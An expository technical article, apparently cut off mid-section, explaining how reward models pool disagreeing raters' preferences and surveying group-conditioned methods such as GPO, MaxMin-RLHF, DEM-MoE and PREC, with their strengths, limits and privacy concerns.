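# Reward Models Conditioned on Groups, and Disagreement Within a Group

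## How a reward model turns many people's choices into one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a language model's answer a numerical score, which should be higher for answers people would prefer. Training a language model on human judgment takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number of human choices, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores for the rest of the training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

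An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the same score whoever asked. A group-conditioned reward model also takes a group, such as a country, a demographic category or a cluster of people with similar tastes, so it can score the same answer high for one group and low for another. The case for adding the group rests on how an ordinary model combines the choices of people who disagree into one score, which can be derived in a few lines of mathematics.

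### From choices to scores

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and from example answers. The next step is to collect comparisons, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct version to imitate. A rater (a person whose judgments serve as training or test data) reads a prompt with two answers and picks one. The two answers and the choice form a preference pair. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other recommends saying you were busy and leaving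 the professor to deal with it. The rater picks the apology.

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. The contractors had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same written instructions. When they judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

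To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater chooses $A$ over $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The same assumption in another form is that the difference of the scores equals the log-odds of the choice:

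$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{1 - P(A \succ B \mid x)}.$$

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that $A$ wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. A score has no meaning by itself, because adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps, and so the predictions, unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues describe an older interpretation of the Bradley-Terry formula, from the theory of choice. A person assigns a fixed value to each option but perceives that value with random error, and so sometimes picks the option they value less. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that this person picks one option over another. RLHF applies the formula to the choices of many people, which, as Liu and colleagues note, assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism.

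The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer replaced, so that its output is a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the following loss small on average over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss grows as the chosen answer's score falls relative to the rejected answer's. It is 0.13 when the chosen answer is ahead by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen answer is behind by 2 points.

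### From scores to a policy

The finished reward model then serves to train the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy $\pi$ should earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The objective for each prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

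The second term is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they part; $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training can push the policy towards strange answers that happen to score well, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those the raters saw. The penalty also preserves some variety. The best policy under this objective has a closed form,

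$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so the starting model's probabilities shift towards answers with higher scores, and the shift is sharper when $\beta$ is small, which matters a good deal for a group whose members are split.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the closed form so that the reward becomes $\beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The remaining log-ratio terms replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss, and supervised training on the preference pairs then adjusts the policy directly, without reinforcement learning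 or sampling new answers. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and treats a divided set of raters the same way a reward model does.

### What one score does with two groups

Suppose that a large number of raters judge the same pair, and that a share $p$ of them choose $A$. Let $d$ be the gap that the reward model assigns. The average loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

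The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero exactly when $\sigma(d) = p$. The fitted gap is therefore $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the log-odds of the pooled share. If the raters belong to different groups, the pooled share is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by how much of the data each group supplies. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive this result and describe it as an implicit averaging over groups.

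If 80% of raters belong to a group that picks $A$ nine times in ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that picks it one time in ten, the pooled share of choices for $A$ is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

| | Part of the raters | Share choosing A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 90% | +2.20 |
| Smaller group | 20% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 100% | 74% | +1.05 |

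The smaller group's choices reduce the gap from 2.20 to 1.05, but the gap still favours $A$, as the larger group does. Members of the smaller group would choose $B$ nine times in ten, but they get a policy trained towards $A$. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward must serve a group with distinctive preferences.

The pooled gap also differs from the average of the groups' own gaps, which is $0.8 \times 2.20 - 0.2 \times 2.20 = 1.32$. The two differ because pooling averages the probabilities, and $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference adds little more to the pooled share than a fairly strong one. We also can't infer the groups' preferences from the pooled 74%, because the same number results if every rater picks $A$ 74% of the time, or if half of them pick it 98% of the time and the other half toss a coin. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany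 and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that anonymous preference pairs, however many, are not enough to learn the average reward across types of user.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is absent from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Because a preference pair doesn't record how much is at stake for the person choosing, training on everyone's pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need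 the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

With three answers, one set of scores can no longer reproduce even the pooled shares. Add an answer $C$ to the example, and let the larger group pick $B$ over $C$ 90% of the time and the smaller group 10%. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the larger picks $A$ over $C$ 98.8% of the time and the smaller 1.2%, which makes a pooled share of 79%. But scores that match the pooled shares for the other two pairs put $A$ 1.05 points above $B$ and $B$ 1.05 above $C$, which implies a share of 89%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones.

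Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case of unlimited data, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer drawn at random from those in the comparisons. This ranking can favor an answer that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium one has the highest Borda count because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either rival. The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers swap places when a third answer's frequency among the comparisons rises from 2%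 to 4%, even though users' preferences stay the same.

Real training departs from this perfect fit, mostly in ways that make matters worse. Many developers first reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote. The 74% then becomes 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite gap. When each pair has only one label, the label doesn't show how raters would split, and the reward model can only generalize from similar pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both on majority votes and on every individual label, and tested them on held-out pairs with several raters each. With either method, the models gave similar score gaps to pairs that divided the raters and pairs on which they agreed. So a small score gap may not mean that people are split, and a large one is weak evidence that they agree.

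### Pluralistic alignment and its three aims

Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make models represent such differences between people, which standard practice treats as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows a stated perspective or group. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

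Success means something different for each aim. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Covering the range means presenting the case for a broad expansion, for an expansion with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. Steering means, for example, prioritizing access for people with limited mobility and arguing coherently from that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% over the three options, matching frequencies means giving the three answers in those proportions.

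Group-conditioned rewards are mainly a tool for steering, since the model should follow the group it is conditioned on. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested such models so that communities with different values could use different versions, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models under the same aim. Group-conditioned rewards can also partly help with frequencies. A developer could draw answers from each group's policy in proportion to the group's size, but the answers within a group would match its members' views only if the score and the penalty $\beta$ happened to preserve the proportions of those views. These rewards do little directly to cover the range of answers, because a high score for one answer does not make the model present the others. Published work has a similar slant. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29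 studies by aim and by whose judgments set the standard, and for countries and demographic subgroups they counted 16 entries on steering, 15 on frequencies and none on coverage.

A group label only partly settles whose judgments set the standard, which is a separate choice from the aim. Sorensen and colleagues observe that there may be a single right answer for a model conditioned on an ethical theory, while a population may still disagree. A group-conditioned model would give the smaller group in the worked example its own gap of −2.20, but that number would come from the same averaging, now within the group. The gap fits a group in which every member picks $A$ one time in ten, and equally well one in which a tenth of the members always pick $A$ and the rest always pick $B$. A separate score for each group therefore still doesn't show whether its members differ from one another.

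## Ways to make a reward model depend on a group

Write $r(x,A,g)$ for the score that a group-conditioned reward model gives answer $A$ to prompt $x$ when the group is $g$. The Bradley-Terry assumption then applies within each group:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, g) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,g) - r(x,B,g)\big).$$

The predictions depend only on differences between scores within a group, so the scores of different groups have no common zero. If an answer scores 5 for Canadians and 3 for Nigerians, that doesn't mean it pleases Canadians more. A developer who wants to know which group a policy serves worst has to add an assumption about how scores compare across groups.

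### What counts as a group

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, let a group be any collection of agents. That definition covers several quite different things.

A questionnaire can record a person's country or a demographic label such as "Hindu" or "college graduate". Both are easy to check, because a survey can sample the same people. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, such a label doesn't explain why any particular person holds a view, and its meaning can change from one survey to the next.

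A community is a group that people join. *ComPO* (2024) uses subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums. Members of a forum may agree because they picked up its norms or because it attracted people who already agreed. A role, such as physician or patient, comes with responsibilities, so one person may judge the same answer differently at work and at home.

A clustering algorithm groups raters who make similar choices, without using a predefined list of members. The clusters can reflect shared tastes that cut across demographic lines, but a cluster that predicts choices well may not match any stable value or social group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the same clusters reappear when the data are resampled, and whether they predict answers to new questions better than simple labels do.

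### The group as text in the prompt

The easiest way to supply $g$ is to write it into the prompt, for instance by telling the model to answer as a resident of the American Northeast. Without further training, the model can only use what it already associates with Northeasterners. *ComPO* trains the association instead. Each of its records contains a subreddit's name, a question, two answers and that subreddit's preference, so the same two answers can appear with opposite preferences under different subreddits. Preference training on these records produces a policy that takes the subreddit as an input.

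A group label alone has little effect in small models. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, studied four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 American groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. They rewrote opinion-poll questions as chat queries and looked at those where the groups' most common answers differ. They measured how often each model's preferred stance matched the most common answer in its target group, and how often it matched another group's.

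| How the model learns of the group | Matches its own group | Matches another group |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line label in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the group's answers | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO on the group's preference pairs | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The label is a single line, compared with tens of thousands of preference pairs, so Zhao, Xiao and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

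Demographic labels seem more useful for predicting the average judgment of a group of people than for predicting one person's. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether a given rater would find a text offensive, with and without the rater's demographic profile. With untrained models, adding the profile raised balanced accuracy on individual raters only from 0.587 to 0.589. When the predictions for each text were averaged over all its raters, adding the profile reduced the squared error from 0.191 to 0.132.

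Wang and colleagues explain the difference by splitting a judgment into three parts: what the whole population would say, a shift associated with the profile, and a personal remainder with variance $\sigma^2$. The profile can't help predict the remainder, but in the average of $n$ people's judgments the remainder adds only $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error, so improvements in the other two parts become visible. Some of the gain comes from better estimates of what the general population would say, even though those shouldn't depend on one rater's profile. Asking the model to reason explicitly about how the profile might matter generally improved these population estimates more than supplying the profile alone.

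Demographic text can also change a reward model's scores unintentionally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept an answer fixed and changed only the demographic attribute in the prompt. The reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher under white and male prompts. A constant shift like this cancels out in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method that compares only answers to the same prompt. (The "group" in its name is a batch of answers, not people.) But the reward model also gave a bonus to answers written for the prompt it was scoring. That bonus doesn't cancel out, so it rewards the policy for tailoring answers to the user's race or gender.

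A model given no group label still agrees more with some groups than with others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared the judgments of such models with those of different groups. Models without instruction training were always closest to white raters by race and to raters with a college degree by education. Instruction-trained models varied more. On offensiveness, 9 of 12 were closest to raters with a high-school education or less.

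A label that changes a model's answers may therefore be moving them anywhere. Wu and Bodhwani give a simple test. Let $P_0$ be the model's distribution of answers without the label, $P_g$ the distribution with it, and $H_g$ the distribution among real members of the group. For some measure of distance $D$, compute

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, H_g) - D(P_g, H_g).$$

A positive $\Delta_g$ means that the label moved the model's answers closer to the group's. A stereotype would also change the answers, but it could move them further from the group's and make $\Delta_g$ negative.

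### A separate model for each group

The last two rows of the table come from models with one adapter per group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the rest of the model stays fixed. One group's data can't interfere with another's, and a developer can test each adapter alone. But each adapter needs its own training data, and Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used between 13,500 and 28,170 preference pairs for every group.

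Training improved the match for every group, but by different amounts, even though each group had the same amount of data. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. They had also matched men better than women, but the adapters for women improved about three times as much as those for men and ended up with the better match. Training also changed how readily the models gave in to a user's opinion, even on factual questions unrelated to any group, and the pattern of changes differed from group to group.

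These adapters learn only a group's most common view. In each preference pair, the chosen reply argued for the most popular survey answer and the rejected reply argued for another. On a yes-or-no question, a group split 51 to 49 therefore produces the same kind of pairs as a unanimous group. The evaluation also counted only the most common answer, and Zhao, Xiao and colleagues do not claim that the adapters reproduce the spread of views within a group.

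### Learning a group from a few of its judgments

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) dates from 2023, when the usual alternatives were to prompt the model for each group or train it separately for each one. GPO adds a small transformer, separate from the language model, that takes some of a group's known preferences as examples and predicts the rest.

GPO takes as input an embedding $e_i$ of each prompt and answer together, made by averaging the language model's internal vectors for all the tokens. Each embedding is paired with a preference score $s_i$. In the experiments, this score is the group share, the fraction of the group's members who chose that answer in a survey. If 55% of a group answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the question gives two data points, one for "yes" with a score of 0.55 and one for "no" with a score of 0.45.

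In each training step, GPO picks a group at random and splits its $n$ points in two. The module sees both the embeddings and the scores of the first $m$, the context points. For the remaining target points it sees only the embeddings and has to predict the scores. All answers to one question stay on the same side of the split, so the module can't work out a missing share by subtraction. Training minimizes

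$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(s_i^g \mid e_{1:n},\, s_{1:m}^g\big)\Big].$$

The module trains on many groups and learns how a group's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. It can then make predictions for a new group from the context points alone, without changing any weights.

The order of the survey answers shouldn't affect the prediction. GPO therefore gives the transformer no information about position, joins each embedding and its score into a single token, and lets target tokens attend only to context tokens. These changes raised the score for agreement with the survey by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with an ordinary transformer.

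Zhao, Dang and Grover tested GPO on 22 American groups, with 500 contested questions from Pew Research Center polls, and on 14 countries, with 2,554 questions from international surveys. They trained on 40, 60 or 80% of the groups and tested on the others, giving each new group 15 or 20 context samples. For the American groups, the agreement score on a question with $N$ ordered options is

$$1 - \frac{W(P_{\text{model}}, P_{\text{group}})}{N-1},$$

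where the Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how much probability has to move, and how many options along, to turn one distribution into the other.

On average, GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method for the American groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. For the American groups, the next-best method was a language model fine-tuned to read a group's answers in its prompt. High absolute scores can be misleading, because a model can score well while missing much of the group. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options, and a model puts all its probability on the first. Half the probability has to move one step to match the group's answers, so the model still scores $1 - 0.5/3 = 0.83$ although it has missed half the group.

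A separate reward model for each group was one of the weaker baselines. It did worse than fine-tuning the language model on the group's answers, and Zhao, Dang and Grover suspect that it overfitted. It had only the same 15 or 20 samples to learn from, so the result is little evidence against separate reward models in general.

Giving GPO an embedded description of the group lowered its score from 0.946 to 0.926 when 80% of the groups were used for training. The researchers guess that the small module can't use a description of an unfamiliar group because, unlike a language model, it has no knowledge of the world.

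GPO is trained on group shares, so it keeps the spread of answers within a group. If a group splits 55 to 45, the module's predictions stay split, whereas the adapters trained on most common answers lose this split. Each respondent answered once, so the shares don't show whether individual members waver. The spread can disappear when the module is used as a reward model, as Zhao, Dang and Grover propose. For example, drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score would return the 55% answer every time. Their paper describes how to extend GPO to free-text answers and preference pairs, but its experiments cover only multiple-choice surveys.

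### Experts chosen by demographics

A network can also share most of what it learns across groups and keep some parts for particular kinds of people. A mixture of experts contains several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that selects a few of them for each input. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEM-MoE, a mixture of experts whose gate receives the rater's demographics as input.

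The input $v$ joins three vectors: one for the text, one for the individual rater and one for the rater's demographic attributes. The gate computes a weight for each expert, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wv + b)$, and keeps the two or three largest. The output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs,

$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j\, f_j(v),$$

and a last layer turns $h$ into a predicted rating. Extra terms in the loss keep the experts in roughly even use and push them to compute different things. Nobody assigns an expert to women or to the over-sixties, so any such specialization has to emerge in training.

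DEM-MoE predicts how a person will rate a text, for example its toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. It doesn't score answers to a prompt, but a reward model could use the same routing. Xu and colleagues compared it with other predictors on five datasets. It had the lowest error for every demographic group on the largest dataset, which has 107,620 social-media comments and 17,172 raters. It also did well on offensive comments and doctor-patient conversations. A fine-tuned language model did better on harmful chatbot dialogues, where demographics predicted little.

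These results don't isolate the value of groups, because DEM-MoE also has a vector for each rater. In four of the datasets, between 85 and 92% of raters appear in both the training and the test data, so the model can learn their personal habits. For the social-media comments the overlap is only 40%, so the success there is stronger evidence that groups help.

### Groups inferred from choices

MaxMin-RLHF, published in 2024, combined three things: a proof that a single reward fails distinctive groups, a loop that finds groups from raters' choices, and a training objective that protects the worst-off group. For the theorem, let $\eta(u)$ be group $u$'s part of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues need these premises:

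1. The reward is linear. Each prompt and answer has a feature vector of length at most $D$, and the score is the product of that vector with a vector of parameters. Each group has its own parameters $\phi_u$, and the single reward model has $\phi$.
2. There is unlimited data, and the single model's choice probabilities equal the weighted average of the groups' probabilities.
3. One group $u$ stands out. Some other group $j$ is farther from $u$ than from any third group, by a margin $\epsilon > 0$. On a single pair of answers, the distance between two groups is the difference between their group shares.
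4. The policy gives every answer at least some minimum probability, and the features vary enough that different parameters always produce different rewards.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that the pooled choice probabilities lie at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ away from group $u$'s own. In the example with two groups, the shares are 90% and 10%, so $\epsilon = 0.8$. The smaller group supplies 20% of the data, so its bound is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which is exactly the distance between its 10% and the pooled 74%. The larger group's bound is 0.16, which also equals its distance from the pooled share.

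Under premise 1, probabilities can't change faster than $4D$ times the change in the parameters, so

$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

With premise 4, this mismatch carries over to the policy. Measured by group $u$'s own reward and penalty, the policy trained on the single reward falls short of the best policy for $u$ by at least

$$C \left(\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D}\right)^{2}.$$

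The constant $C$ shrinks as the penalty $\beta$ grows, because a larger penalty keeps every policy closer to the starting model. The published theorem leaves the mismatch $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared, but its proof squares it. Squaring makes the mismatch smaller because it is below 1, so the proof supports only the smaller bound.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one. It can hold for a single pair of answers, but it generally fails with three or more, as in the earlier example with answer $C$. The theorem still correctly predicts that the shortfall grows as a group becomes more distinctive and supplies less of the data. But it treats each group as a single set of probabilities and has no term for disagreement within the group.

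Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect by training a single reward model on different mixtures of preferences from two simulated groups of raters. They simulated the groups by instructing GPT-4 to prefer either answers that an elementary-school student could easily understand or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
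|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At two to one, the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

To find the groups, MaxMin-RLHF uses a version of the expectation-maximization algorithm. It starts with several reward models and alternates between two steps. First it assigns each rater to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, that is, the $u$ with the largest product

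$$\prod \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

over that rater's preference pairs. Then it retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle.

The policy then maximizes the reward of whichever group has the least:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour. The idea comes from egalitarian theories of social choice. (Group-robust versions of DPO apply a similar worst-case rule without a separate reward model.) The groups matter only during training, so everyone still gets the same policy. Because the groups' scores have no common zero, adding a constant to all of one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off, even though the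 predicted choices of the group with the shifted scores stay the same.

In a first experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward gave positive but long reviews, and max-min training gave reviews that were positive and short. Those two wishes are easy to reconcile. The larger experiment used three pairs of opposed instructions and a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's. These are the win rates for the minority preference:

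| Minority preference | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only specialists can understand it | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Very informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The raters used for clustering were evenly split between the two preferences, so the 1:1 column is a fairer comparison than the last column, where the contrast looks large. Against the 1:1 column, max-min training leads by 8, 2 and 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt is worth about two points.

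After four rounds, the clustering had put every rater in the right cluster. The task was very easy, because all 40 simulated raters in a group followed the same instruction, the two instructions in a pair were opposites, and Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of clusters to two, the true number. The experiment shows that the loop can recover clearly separated groups. Real raters who share some tastes but not others would be harder to cluster.

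### Recent versions

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, went some way towards that harder test with a method called PREC. Users watch short stretches of a robot's movement and label each one good or bad. PREC first trains a shared encoder on everyone's recordings, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state changes from one moment to the next. It then fits a small reward model for each of $K$ clusters on top of the encoder, and trains one policy per cluster.

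The clustering loop resembles the one in MaxMin-RLHF, with one repair. If a cluster briefly contains only two or three users, its reward model can overfit to their few labels and spoil the next round of assignments. PREC therefore gives user $i$ the weight

$$\omega_{ik} = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\hat z_i = k],\, \nu\big)$$

in training cluster $k$, where $\hat z_i$ is the user's assigned cluster and $\nu$ is a number below 1. Users count fully in their own cluster and a little in all the others.

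The tests used 30 scripted users in simulation. Each user gave their own weights to three features of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, so members of the same cluster could differ. With two clusters, PREC grouped the users only slightly better than the best simple method, but with five it scored 0.54 against 0.27 on a standard measure of how well clusters separate. With 50 or 100 labels per user, policies for three or five clusters served both the average user and the worst-off 30% better than a single shared policy or individual ones. This advantage mostly persisted when errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels. Scripted users are still much more consistent than real people, because each one applied a fixed formula apart from the added errors. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

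*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes a similar method for language models, which assigns raters to clusters while learning a reward model for each cluster. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses a later stage, policy training with GRPO. GRPO rescales rewards within each batch of answers, which favours the dominant preference when the rewards come from a mixture of preferences. The personalized version can take its preference groups from user identifiers or from clustering.

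Newer work on culture applies the idea to reward models more loosely. *CRISP* (2026) trains a reward model for scenarios in which the cultural norm is implicit, so the culture enters through the content of the prompt. It then uses the reward model's scores to train a policy. According to *CRISP*, the method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) balances a reward model's preferences across cultural subcommunities, which would at least take into account that a culture contains different groups.

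GPO, MaxMin-RLHF, DEM-MoE and PREC are all research prototypes. None of the four papers reports a released system that uses a group-conditioned reward model.

### The case for groups

The practical argument for grouping users is that one person supplies too little data. If 30 users give 50 labels each, a reward model for one user has 50 labels to learn from, while a model for one of three equal clusters has 500. Pooling also averages out careless labels. A model that takes a user's demographic group or country as input can serve a new user before they have expressed any preference.

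Having only a few groups also makes the policies easier to inspect. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, for which American regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. These checks are feasible for three policies but may not be if every patient has their own.

Modeling groups separately can reveal errors that are hidden in the overall total. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates is badly wrong about both but still predicts the overall 50% exactly. A developer can find the mistake only by comparing the model's predictions for each group with that group's answers. This argument for modeling groups is strongest when the groups are named, since nobody can survey "cluster 3" without first working out who belongs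 to it.

### The case against groups

The most serious objection is that a group's score is a poor guide to its members. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. A model that applies the group's average to each member will often be wrong, and the mistake will look like a stereotype to the person it misjudges. Models can also exaggerate real differences. When Zhao, Dang and Grover gave Llama 2 a group's description, its answers to a climate question were concentrated on one option instead of matching the group's actual spread. Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which groups agree, because a model that shows a difference on those questions is amplifying a stereotype.

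Making groups narrower leaves few people in each. The doctor-patient dataset in the DEM-MoE study has 589 raters with 478 different combinations of demographic attributes, an average of 1.2 raters per combination. A group that small provides little more data than a single person. Xu and colleagues tried using language models to simulate ratings from the missing people. On two of the five datasets, all four models predicted real ratings less accurately than always guessing the dataset's average. The researchers warn that simulated ratings risk reducing people to their demographic categories, and advise against substituting them for real judgments.

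Conditioning a reward model on groups can reduce users' privacy, which accuracy scores don't measure. GPO's American groups include Muslims, atheists, conservatives and people earning less than $30,000 a year. A chatbot that adapted to such groups would have to ask users about their religion, politics and income, or guess. Clustering users by their choices avoids these questions but requires a record of each person's choices, which may reveal the same facts.

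Some people fit several groups and others fit none. A Hispanic Protestant woman in the South belongs to four of GPO's 22 groups, and the method doesn't determine which one should shape her answers. A Catholic in the Midwest earning $60,000 has no group for religion, region or income. Clustering assigns everyone to the nearest cluster, however far away it is. Reward models of single users avoid the problem, but they need data from each user that grouping was meant to make unnecessary.

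## What it means for a group to be inconsistent

Suppose ten nurses compare a short answer to a patient's question, $A$, with a detailed one, $B$, and five choose each. A group-conditioned reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives the two answers the same score for nurses. Equal scores are correct whether five nurses firmly want the short answer and the other five the detailed one, or none of the ten has any idea which is better.

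Disagreement between members is one kind of within-group inconsistency. The others are individual ambiguity (a person's own uncertainty about which answer is better), preferences that change over time, careless labels, and cyclic majorities (most members prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A). These can look alike in a single round of choices, but most can be told apart by having the same nurses judge the same answers again.

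| Kind | Example | If the nurses choose again |
|---|---|---|
| Members disagree | Five firmly want $A$, five firmly want $B$ | Everyone repeats their choice |
| Individual ambiguity | Each finds the answers about equally good and picks one on a whim | About half switch |
| Change over time | Each has a clear preference today, but some will have another next week | Few switch today, more next week |
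| Careless labels | Each has a preference, but some misread or click the wrong button | Some switch, even on pairs with an obvious answer |
| Majority cycle | Most prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to a third answer $C$, and $C$ to $A$ | Everyone repeats their choice |

These call for different responses. A developer can give indifferent nurses either answer, but firm camps need different answers, and careless labels need replacing.

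### One share fits many groups

Let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ picks $A$. The group share $p$ is the average of the $p_i$, and if each member labels the pair once, $p$ is all that can be learned from the labels. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove exactly how much this leaves undetermined about the individual $p_i$. They include people who would rather answer "equal" or "I can't compare these" but have to pick a side, and assume that $p_i = 1/2$ for these people.

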